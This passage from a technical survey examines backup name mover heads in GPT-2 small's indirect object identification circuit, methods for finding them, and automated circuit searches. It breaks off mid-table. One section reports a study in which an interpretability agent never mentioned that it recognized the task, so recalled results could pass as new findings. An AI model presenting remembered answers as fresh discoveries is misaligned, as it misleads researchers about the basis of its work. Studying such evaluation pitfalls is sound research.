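Gong and colleagues removed all three primaries, whereas Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 in place. This difference can't explain why 10.6's direct contribution rose, because 10.6 is in the same layer as 10.0 and can't read its output. Removing 10.0 could affect 10.6's measured contribution only through the final normalization, and that rescaling would have to triple the contribution to account for the whole rise.

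The kind of disturbance is a more promising explanation. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, while the swap changes only what differs between the two sentences and preserves what they share, such as a signal that some name has been copied. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure excludes this shared part. If 10.6 responds to the shared part, zeroing the primaries could increase its attention to both names by the same factor. For example, if its attention to "Mary" rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and its attention to "John" from 0.1 to 0.2, the gap between them would double, and so would the head's support for "Mary", even though the primaries' preference for one name over the other played no part.

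The two studies also measured different effects of 10.6. The rise to 0.21 is in its direct contribution to the answer, while the slope describes its total effect, which includes how later heads respond. If 10.6 writes more strongly towards "Mary", the negative name mover 11.10 may suppress her name more strongly. This suppression could hide a real change in 10.6, though it would have to cancel almost all of that change.

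Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements fall in between. They also measured total effects, but they replaced the primaries' outputs with those from ABC prompts, and the effect of 10.6 rose by 0.10. So a rise doesn't require zero ablation, and later heads don't always mask it. But the result isn't cleanly comparable with the swap, because they removed 10.0 and used ABC prompts.

The size of 10.6's response is out of line with the other backups in that comparison too. The rises that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 are three to five times the slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report. For 10.6 the ratio is about eight, but its slope is uncertain enough that the ratio could be much lower.

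An experiment on the paired sentences could distinguish between these explanations by changing the outputs of only heads 9.6 and 9.9 in small steps, once towards their outputs on the partner sentence and once towards zero. At each step, it would record head 10.6's attention to "Mary", direct contribution and total effect for each prompt separately, with the same intact partner run as the reference.

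If the direct contribution rose along both routes while the total effect stayed flat during the swap, later components would be masking the response. A rise only on the route to zero would mean that head 10.6 responds to something the primary heads write on both sentences. Results on individual prompts would show whether the head switches on. A steady rise from the first step would indicate a standing response, while a flat stretch followed by a jump would indicate gating, which neither study has yet demonstrated.

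## Can a circuit search find the backup heads?

Most methods for finding circuits examine the intact model, where the backup heads add little to what the primary name movers already do. A search can therefore leave them out, and the usual test, faithfulness, will not reveal the omission. To measure faithfulness, one mean-ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and checks that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $M$ is the full model.

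Wang and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.46 for their 26-head circuit and 0.1 for the simpler circuit without backup or negative heads, where a lower score means a closer match to the full model. Even if the 0.1 is a fraction of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which would make it 0.36, the simpler circuit matches the full model at least as well as the larger one.

### Faithfulness and completeness

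The completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. It requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to stay small whichever heads $K$ one removes. Wang and colleagues imagine a model in which an OR joins two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Suppose success gives a logit difference of 3 and failure gives 0. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since $C_1$ alone scores 3. But knocking out $C_1$ in both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3.

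The gap is therefore 3 when $K = C_1$. When $K$ is empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness, so every complete circuit is faithful, though a faithful circuit may be incomplete.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps for their circuit. They then built up $K$ greedily. At each step, they randomly drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads and added the one that increased the gap most. The algorithm printed in their appendix instead picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. It found similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit, so adding the backup and negative heads did not fix the worst failures.

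The backup heads may have little to do with those failures. Wang and colleagues list four of the sets that the greedy search found, and only one includes a backup, head 11.2. All four include at least one induction head and one previous token head, which belong to the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name. The full model may have other ways of detecting the repetition that the circuit lacks. Wang and colleagues did not investigate this, and they describe the sets as hard to interpret because each one mixes heads from several classes.

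### Why the intact model can hide a backup

A search usually scores each head, for example by how much the output changes when the head is ablated. Gradient methods estimate that change with less computation, using the slope of the output with respect to the head's activation. Neither score can detect a backup head that has no effect while the name mover heads are intact.

For a perfectly dormant head, the formula gives the push towards the right answer as $[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w$. The bracket acts as "$q$ OR $a$", where $q$ represents the primaries and $a$ the backup. While the primaries work ($q = 1$), ablating the backup changes nothing, and the slope with respect to $a$, which is $(1-q)\,w$, is also zero. An irrelevant head also has zero slope and zero ablation effect, and it could have the same activation. Gong and colleagues conclude that no score computed from activation, slope and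 ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

The proof describes an extreme case, since the real backups are weak rather than silent, but the same difficulty appears in measurements. *Mechanistic Tomography* reports that, on one template, mean-ablating the three primaries lowers the logit difference by 0.463 and mean-ablating the eight backups lowers it by 0.350. These effects add up to 0.813, but mean-ablating both groups together lowers the logit difference by 1.869. More than half of the joint effect is therefore an interaction that can't be measured by ablating either group alone.

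### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a search that measures this kind of interaction for each head. They call it conditional co-ablation, and it works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary at END.
2. Zero one candidate head, record how the logits change, and repeat this for every candidate.
3. Zero the three primaries together and record the logits again, as a new baseline.
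4. With the primaries still zeroed, zero each candidate in turn and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Reduce each change to one number, its size, and subtract the candidate's size in step 2 from its size in step 4.
6. Rank the candidates by this difference, with the largest growth first.

Write $d_{\text{before}}$ for the change in the logits from removing a head in the intact model, and $d_{\text{after}}$ for the change from removing it once the primaries are gone. The head's score is

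$$\text{growth} = \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{after}}) - \mathcal{E}(d_{\text{before}}) .$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If an ablation raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. Tokens with very low probability in the intact model have little effect on $\mathcal{E}$.

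The subtraction removes the importance a head already had. An S-inhibition head, for example, may matter a great deal both before and after the primaries fail, but it ranks high only if it matters more afterwards. With a single primary $s$, the change in a candidate's effect is the joint effect of removing both heads minus their separate effects, the same calculation as for the two groups above. With three primaries, this change also includes interactions among three or four heads.

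The method needs no gradients and no information about which name is right. For the 141 heads other than the primaries, it takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run. With 48 prompts, this took under six seconds on one GPU. Gong and colleagues also tried adding up only the interactions between a candidate and each single primary. This took twice as many runs and ranked the backups almost as well, so pairs of heads already contain most of the useful signal.

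The table shows the AUC of each ranking, averaged over four samples of 96 prompts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not on the list of eight. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| How the effect of a head is measured | Intact model | Primaries removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
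| Gradient times activation | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Gradient method that limits cancellation between paths | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Removing the primary heads improves all three measures, and then subtracting the intact model's score improves them much more. The gradient method in the last row does nearly as well as full ablation. Comparing the model with and without the primary heads matters most, whichever measure is used.

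### Does the ranking depend on the right heads being removed?

The method does not simply find heads that become more important after any damage. When Gong and colleagues removed each of 16 matched wrong sets of heads, the AUC averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359.

The primary set doesn't have to be complete. Supplying one primary gave an AUC of 0.94, and supplying two gave 0.97. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out primaries. Adding one unrelated head to the three primaries gave an AUC of 0.92, and adding four gave 0.74, so it is probably better to leave out a head when unsure about it.

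Normalization doesn't explain the ranking either, and it made the ranking noisier. The AUC rose to 0.983 when every normalization divisor in the model was held at its intact value. The backups' growth scores fell somewhat, but the other heads' scores fell further, from about zero on average to slightly below zero.

### How good is an AUC of 0.941?

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Those layers contain 33 candidates, 25 of them not on the list, while 108 candidates lie in earlier layers. A rule that put every late head above every early one and ordered the late heads at random would have an expected AUC of

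$$\frac{108 + 25/2}{133} \approx 0.906 .$$

A fairer test is to rank only the late heads, where conditional co-ablation has an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.691 for zero ablation in the intact model. This is better evidence for the method than the headline figure because it shows that the method does more than pick out late layers.

The top of the ranking also mixes backups with other heads. Judged by the original list, four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads, and six are among the first twenty. Average precision, which rewards putting the backups at the top and is 1 for a perfect ranking, is 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient score from the intact model.

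The list of eight documented backup heads is a questionable standard because its cut-off was arbitrary and it omits heads, such as 11.6, that respond to the loss of the primary name movers. After the knockout, holding the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. Some of the method's apparent mistakes may therefore be heads that do help compensate for the loss.

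The list also includes heads 9.0 and 9.7, which come too early to react to the primaries but must still rank fairly high. The AUC is the share of unlisted heads that each backup outranks, averaged over the eight backups. An AUC of 0.941 means the eight shares add up to about 7.53. Even if the six later backups outranked every unlisted head, 9.0 and 9.7 would have to outrank at least 76% of the unlisted heads on average. With normalization frozen, the same calculation gives 93%.

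The outputs of these two heads cannot change, so a high score shows that the model has come to depend more on a head, not that the head has changed what it does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw almost no change in the effect of these two heads, but they measured only the logit difference, whereas Gong and colleagues measured the whole output.

By Gong and colleagues' measure of size, less than 1% of each backup's effect lies along the direction that separates the two names. The rest could include a change in how likely any name is compared with a word such as "the". The ranking is evidence that the backups' influence on the output grows, but other measurements are needed to show that the growth favours "Mary".

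Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the logit difference is closer to how Wang and colleagues found the backups, and it gives a higher AUC of 0.971. But it requires knowing the right answer, and its top eight repeatedly include the negative name mover 10.7, which suppresses "Mary" less after the knockout. The ranking doesn't distinguish this reduced suppression from a head promoting "Mary" more.

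### Can one find them without removing anything?

Some measurements of the intact model do almost as well as conditional co-ablation, or better. Ranking heads by how much they attend from END to the indirect object gives an AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by co-activation, the tendency of a head's output to be large on the same prompts as the primaries' outputs, gives 0.93.

Neither result contradicts the proof about dormant heads, which covers only scores based on a head's activation, slope and individual ablation effect. The attention ranking uses the head's attention pattern as well, and the co-activation ranking compares the head with the primaries. Both also depend on something the researcher already knows, either that a name mover should attend to "Mary" or which heads are the primaries. Much of the apparent success of these two rankings comes from favouring late heads. When Gong and colleagues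 ranked only the last three layers, the AUCs fell to 0.79 for attention and 0.78 for co-activation, below the 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

How poorly the intact scores perform also depends on the kind of ablation. Under mean ablation, removing heads one at a time from the intact model gives an AUC of 0.753, higher than the 0.665 that Gong and colleagues use as the strongest intact baseline. Conditional co-ablation also improves, to 0.974. The gap remains large, but using only zero ablation somewhat exaggerates it.

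### Adding the new heads to the circuit

Finding the right heads should also make the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues test this by knocking out only the primary name movers, and define incompleteness as the gap between the circuit's drop in logit difference and the full model's. This test is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. If the model's logit difference fell from 3.5 to 3.3 and the circuit's fell from 2.0 to 1.8, the incompleteness would be zero, even though the circuit's logit difference would be 1.5 below the model's both before and after the knockout.

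| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that matter most once the primaries are gone | 0.18 |
| With the top eight from the best intact gradient score | 0.31 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |

Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation halves the gap, which is slightly better than adding the documented backups. The top eight heads by gradient score reduce the gap about as much as the documented backups do, though none of them is a documented backup. The heads with the largest effects after the knockout reduce it the most, and only one of them is a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the backups, because different sets of heads can give a circuit the same average response to the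 knockout.

Gong and colleagues therefore added a test in the opposite direction. They zeroed the primaries together with eight selected heads and compared the logit difference on each prompt with its value after zeroing the primaries and the documented backups. The average error was 0.99 for the heads from conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 2.70 for the heads from the gradient score. Conditional co-ablation's advantage over random heads is statistically reliable but small. Its error is also large, given that zeroing the primaries and the documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

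The selected set of heads resembles the documented set much more closely in its effect on the whole output distribution than in its effect on the choice between the two names. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.17 for conditional co-ablation and 0.47 for random heads.

Conditional co-ablation also needs the primary heads as an input. Wang and colleagues had already identified them in GPT-2 small. For a new task, a researcher would first have to find the primary heads by some other method, and self-repair can make those look unimportant too. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.29 when they removed head 9.9 alone.

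### Searching for interactions without known primaries

One could avoid this requirement by ablating many random groups of heads and fitting a model with a term for each head and each pair. *Mechanistic Tomography* tests the idea on an artificial system with 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs, one of which imitates redundancy. Only four terms were present, so a fitting method that looks for a few large terms could recover them from 64 to 72 group measurements.

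The IOI circuit would be harder. The three primaries and eight backups form 24 pairs, and the interaction between the two groups averages only about 0.045 per pair. A method that relies on interactions being few and large could easily miss many small ones. It would probably find the negative name movers first, because their interaction with the primaries averages about 0.3 per pair in *Mechanistic Tomography*. That paper's IOI experiments fitted interactions between the known groups of heads and did not try to discover the groups.

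### What automated circuit searches find

ACDC, a widely used automated search, treats the model as a graph of connections between components and removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such search on the IOI task missed the negative name movers and the previous token heads. A lower threshold, which kept 443 of 32,923 connections, recovered both, but also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When the search used the logit difference to judge each removal, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold.

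Pruning one connection at a time works poorly when components are redundant. In the OR example, whichever circuit the search tests first seems unnecessary, because the other one still works. The search deletes it and must then keep the other. Likewise, the search might delete a primary head and keep its backup, depending on which it tests first.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, address this problem by sorting connections into logic gates. Connections into the same component form an AND gate if the component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. To find the OR-like paths that standard searches can omit, they combine noising, which corrupts a component during a normal run, with denoising, which restores it during a corrupted run. Corrupting one input to an OR gate has no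 effect while another still works, but restoring one input is enough to recover the result.

Head 9.9 behaves much like an input to an OR gate. Corrupting its output on the IOI prompt has little effect on performance, but restoring that output in a run on the ABC prompt improves performance a great deal. Denoising may miss some backups, though, because it restores what a head writes in the intact model. Head 11.2 writes mainly towards "John" when the primaries are intact, so restoring that output should not increase the model's preference for "Mary". To measure what 11.2 can contribute, one has to knock out the primaries and let its output change in response.

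Chen and colleagues used ACDC to extract the gates in the IOI circuit and found that OR gates usually connect functions in nearby layers. The primary and backup name movers are close together, which fits this pattern but doesn't by itself show that they form OR gates. AND gates nearly always took inputs from heads with different functions, while ADDER gates relied more on MLPs and often combined early and late layers.

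Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) give a broader comparison in their paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software library for finding and testing circuits. They ran six search methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. Their table also gives two faithfulness scores. For one, they replaced the values of everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt, and for the other, they set those values to zero.

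| Method | How it searches | Faithfulness, contrasting prompt | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Published heads found, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | gradients averaged along a path | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | gradients along an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | pruning connections | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | training a mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
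| CD-T | splitting activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

Three methods score perfectly on the first faithfulness test but miss at least a third of the published heads. CD-T does well on both tests, but its top 15 components include 12 MLPs and none of the published heads. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to converting its set of connections into a fixed number of components, not to the search itself.

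High faithfulness is also easier to achieve here than the comparison of 15 components suggests. The circuits that Seth and colleagues tested for faithfulness kept about 70% of the model at the setting they used. A circuit that large could contain most of the backups even if the search identified none of them as important.

The results don't show how many backups each method found, because the comparison doesn't score them separately. Seth and colleagues describe their 15-head reference as covering six classes, including the backups, but Wang and colleagues list 24 heads in those classes, so the reference must leave out nine.

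### Running the search again

An automated search could also copy the original procedure by removing what it finds and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that represent whether something is animate. It removed each circuit's connections and reran EAP-IG on what was left. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness, which suggests that there was no compact second circuit that this search could find.

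This test could easily miss backups like those in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues removed only the three heads at the end of the circuit and left in place the S-inhibition heads, which direct other heads towards "Mary". Removing the whole IOI circuit would also remove that signal, leaving the backups with little information about which name to copy. A search for one stage's backups therefore has to leave the earlier stages working. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* notes that its result does not rule out more distributed forms of redundancy.

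Some researchers have continued to look for the backup heads by hand. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) traced the IOI circuit at successive stages of fine-tuning and found backup heads by knocking out the name movers and checking which other heads took over. It tested completeness by removing whole classes of heads. The original circuit had passed this kind of test before the greedy search found larger gaps in it.

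### Can AI agents rediscover the circuit?

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, but the IOI circuit is a poor test of whether they can discover anything, because a model can recall much of the circuit from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the circuit without running any experiments. It named the three primary name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It also made mistakes, such as listing heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads. The answer printed in the paper mentions other name movers in layers 9 to 11 but doesn't list the backups as a separate class.

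Haklay and colleagues had built an agent to explain what each head in a known circuit of this model does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. If the researchers had not asked it directly, they could easily have mistaken remembered results for new findings.

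Memory doesn't explain everything the agent did. Haklay and colleagues gradually mixed the experimental results with a randomly shuffled copy of the same results. The agent's explanations became much worse once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, which would not happen if it were only reciting from memory. Below 70%, accuracy barely fell, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was relying on memory.

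The agent received a list of heads to explain, so the experiment did not test whether it could find the backups. The list had 18 heads in six groups, matching the counts for the published circuit without its backups.

A fairer test could start by shuffling the order of the heads within each layer, so that an agent can't find the backups by recalling their numbers. This doesn't change what the model computes, because the heads in a layer work in parallel. The agent might still remember that this model has late heads that take over when the name movers fail, so a real test of discovery would need a task whose backups nobody has yet described.

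## What do these heads do in GPT-2 small outside this task?

The name "backup name mover head" describes what a head does after one ablation on one kind of sentence. The name "negative name mover" was also too narrow for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues found that the head's main role, across all the text the model was trained on, is copy suppression. The eight backups may also have other functions unrelated to replacing the primary name movers.

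A backup head can appear in results for another task because it copies something in the intact model, because it fills in for a head that researchers have removed, or because a search ranked it highly among the model's components. It is a backup in that task too only if it fills in for other heads, and researchers can detect this only by ablating the heads it might replace.

### Copying random tokens

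Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, each followed by an exact copy of itself. Such text has no grammar and few names, but in the second half the next token is predictable because it is the token that followed the current one the first time. Accidental repeats rarely make this prediction ambiguous, since 100 random tokens contain on average about 0.1 matching pairs.

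For each head, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token. Most of the primary, backup and negative name movers wrote along this direction, with the negative heads lowering the correct token's logit. They inferred that these heads help predict the next token from context in general.

This is the broadest evidence that the backups do ordinary copying, because the model was intact and the tokens were arbitrary. But the finding is about a majority of 13 heads, which could be as few as seven. Five of those could be the primaries and negative name movers, so the finding strictly requires only two of the backups. The dot product also doesn't measure how much worse the prediction would be without a given head. And the test didn't knock out the primaries, so it can't show whether the backups copy more without them.

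### When the IOI prompts change

When "Mary" also occurs twice, GPT-2 small makes more mistakes and gives "Mary" an average probability of only 36%, but it still usually ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" in these prompts. The original circuit carries over to them, even though the rule of discarding repeated names should fail.

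That doesn't settle whether the backups' role changes, because a circuit can succeed without them. The backups probably depend on the S-inhibition heads to tell the two names apart, and that signal may well be weaker on prompts that repeat both names. Testing this would require knocking out the primary name movers on those prompts and measuring the backups again, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

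While studying the position signal, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that the word "and" also matters. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts, and measured the result on a scale where 0% is the logit difference with those outputs set to zero and 100% is the logit difference with them intact.

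When the prompts were altered to use different names and to include filler text both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", 43% remained. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). The position signal therefore seems to record mainly whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

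Kissane and colleagues then followed this signal through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the attention of primary name mover 9.9. Its effect depended on the order of the names:

- In "Mary and John", it lowered attention to the name after "and", which is the wrong answer.
- In "John and Mary", it raised attention to the name after "and", which is the right answer.

So an S-inhibition head sometimes directs a name mover toward "Mary" as well as away from "John". The backups can read the same signal, and their behaviour after a knockout may also depend on the order of the names. Gong and colleagues used one template, with the indirect object first, so their measurements would miss such a difference.

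### Three-letter acronyms

Head 10.10 is the clearest case of a backup head with a regular function. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how the model completes prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ", one letter at a time. They built 800 acronyms from random nouns so that the model could not have memorized them. They scored the model by the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, and the score averaged 2.22.

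The heads involved were identified by changing the word whose initial the model had to predict, then replacing each head's output with its output on the changed prompt. Four heads mattered for all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. These "letter mover heads" attend from the latest position to the initial of the relevant word and raise the logit of that letter. In the indirect object identification circuit, 9.9 is a primary name mover and 10.10 is a backup.

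GPT-2 small has separate tokens for a capital letter with and without a space before it. The heads attend to the version with a space and promote the one without, so the copying isn't quite literal. This pattern is clear in the weights when one adds up the contributions of all four heads, but only faint for 8.11 alone. The evidence for 10.10 individually comes from the patching experiment and the head's attention.

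Head 10.10 also has a smaller role in the same task. When García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the earlier words instead, they found that heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 carried information about those words to the position of the next prediction. The effects were much smaller because the model can get the same information from the letters already in the acronym.

The final test started with every attention head mean-ablated, then restored them one at a time. The score was negative with all heads ablated, and restoring 8.11 alone raised it from about −1 to about 2 on the third letter. Head 10.10 was the third restored, after 9.9. The score reached the full model's level once eight heads were restored, which also included 5.8, 4.11, 2.2 and 1.0.

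Five of these eight heads, including 10.10, also belong to the 26-head IOI circuit. A random choice of eight heads would typically include only one or two from that circuit. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both tasks. GPT-2 small evidently reuses some of the same heads for copying in different tasks.

This does not make head 10.10 a backup in the acronym task. Replacing its output clearly hurt performance while 9.9 was working normally, and replacing the output of a head that only takes over when 9.9 fails would have had little effect. Head 10.10 could still do more if 9.9 failed, but García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test for that.

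The weights show that when 9.9 copies a name, its output tends to reduce 10.10's attention to that name, so it is worth ablating 9.9 on acronym prompts. If 9.9 has the same effect with letters, ablating it should make 10.10 attend more to the correct initial and contribute more to the score. If 10.10 doesn't change, its response to 9.9 might be specific to names, or other signals might outweigh 9.9's effect.

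### Comparing years

Not every task that involves copying uses the backup heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 32. They measured the total probability the model gave to later years minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier ones, which came to 81.7%.

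*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* uses path patching with prompts in which the start year ends in "01". The patch makes a component that normally favours years after 1732 favour years after 1701, many of which are too early. The resulting circuit contains the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. None of these heads is a primary or backup name mover.

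The seven heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them to the final position, where the MLPs then raise the probability of larger numbers. This order may explain why the backups are missing. Six of the eight are in layers 10 and 11, too late to supply the MLPs in layers 8 and 9. Copying the start year straight to the output would also give a wrong answer, since the war should end after 1732.

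When only the circuit received the real start year, the score was 72.7%, or 89% of the original. Hanna and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, giving the circuit the "01" prompts and the rest of the model the real ones. The score dropped to −36.6%, so no other heads, including the eight backups, restored performance on the task.

This experiment resembles a test for backups but is harder to pass, because it fed the circuit a false year rather than only removing its information. Any replacement would have had to overcome a wrong answer. The experiment also disrupted the four MLPs that do the comparison, and another copying head could not take over their work. So a head that fills in only for 9.1, for example, could still exist.

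### Looking at each head's features

The acronym and greater-than studies started from a task and looked for the heads involved in it, whereas Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads without starting from a task. For each attention layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction, called a feature, ideally represents one recognizable thing, such as "the current sentence is a question".

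A feature can draw on several heads in a layer. To estimate the share of head $k$ in feature $i$, they split the feature's direction into one piece per head, $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$, and compared the lengths:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert} .$$

If one head's piece has length 0.6 and the lengths of all 12 pieces add up to 1.2, that head's share is one half. They then looked for a common theme among the ten features with the largest share for each head. The table shows what this study and the acronym study found for the eight backups.

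| Head | Apparent role outside the IOI task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | tracks specific concepts, such as what is happening to time or actions done to eyes | features only |
| 9.7 | no individual role reported | – |
| 10.1 | physical or spatial descriptions, such as "up", "full" or "hard" | features only |
| 10.2 | copies digits and completes web addresses | features, then ablation |
| 10.6 | official titles | features only |
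| 10.10 | completes capital letters | features; patching and mean ablation in the acronym task |
| 11.2 | no individual role reported | – |
| 11.9 | no individual role reported | – |

For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.6, the table gives only a label. The labels are based on the autoencoder's weights and a person's reading of example texts, not on how the model's predictions change when the head is removed. They are hypotheses to test, not evidence that these heads act as backups elsewhere.

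The evidence for head 10.2 is stronger. Kissane and colleagues saw two unrelated themes among its features and made a set of artificial prompts for each. One set required the model to copy a digit from earlier in the text, such as the "8" in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and the other required it to predict plausible characters after the start of a web address such as "pic.twitter.com/". When they ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 10 in turn, ablating 10.2 worsened the model's predictions the most on both sets.

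So 10.2 mattered more on these prompts than 10.0, a primary name mover in the same layer. On IOI prompts it is closer to dormant than any other backup, but it is a main component in other text. Copying digits is related to copying names, but completing a web address can require characters that haven't appeared before, so 10.2 isn't purely a copying head.

The features of head 10.10 fit its role in handling acronyms, which adds some support to both studies. The label is incomplete, because 10.10 also copies whole names. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have at least two unrelated roles. They warn that ten features are a small sample, so a head with several roles may appear to have only one.

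None of the backups in the table has a label that mentions name copying, whereas 9.9's label is "copying, usually names". The autoencoders aren't reliable enough to show that moving names is only a minor role for the backups. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 9 to 11 with the autoencoders' reconstructions on IOI prompts, the reconstructions were too inaccurate to study the name movers. They suspect that these layers have a separate feature for each name, such as "the name Mary is next", and that each one is too rare for the autoencoder to learn. A backup could copy names regularly in ordinary text without any of its ten main features showing it.

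## Do other models have backup name movers?

Researchers have documented backup name movers only in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues tested their search method in 2026, they could check it against known backups only in this model's IOI circuit.

Most of the evidence from other models concerns whether they have name movers or whether they repair themselves after an ablation. A model for which both are true may still have no backups, because normalization, the MLPs or weaker suppression could do all the repair. To find a backup name mover, one has to remove the name movers and identify particular heads that then copy the name more strongly.

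### Name movers in other models

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. Wang and colleagues reported no knockout experiments on this model.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the whole IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found the same main stages as in GPT-2 small. Head 19.1, a negative mover, contributed most to the logit difference. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of "Mary", this head attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which helps the right answer. In this respect it resembles head 9.7, one of the eight listed backups in GPT-2 small.

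They then compared the IOI circuit with the one for Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colors and asks for the color of one. The top 2% of heads at each stage of either circuit came to 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both circuits. The circuit for the greater-than task in the same model shared only three of its 18 components with the IOI circuit. The main copying heads were the same for names and colors, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them.

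Neither study removed the movers to look for replacements. Path patching alone could not have revealed any, because it freezes the other heads.

Merullo and colleagues did change the input to the movers. GPT-2 medium got 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts right, although it always chose one of the three colors listed. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The movers' direct contributions roughly tripled on average, so their output depends strongly on earlier heads. A backup would also need to respond to changes in other heads, but no mover was removed here, so the experiment didn't test whether the others would compensate for a missing one.

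An experiment on an earlier stage of the Colored Objects circuit came closer to a test for backups. Three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the question to the final position. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colors. Zeroing the heads had a similar effect. Other heads evidently did not make up for the loss, so a model may have backups for one stage of a circuit but not for others.

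Researchers have also identified copying heads in larger versions of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues identified the Pythia heads in a 2024 study, which Haklay and colleagues used as a reference for their interpretability agent.

| Model | Layers | Heads that copy the name in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
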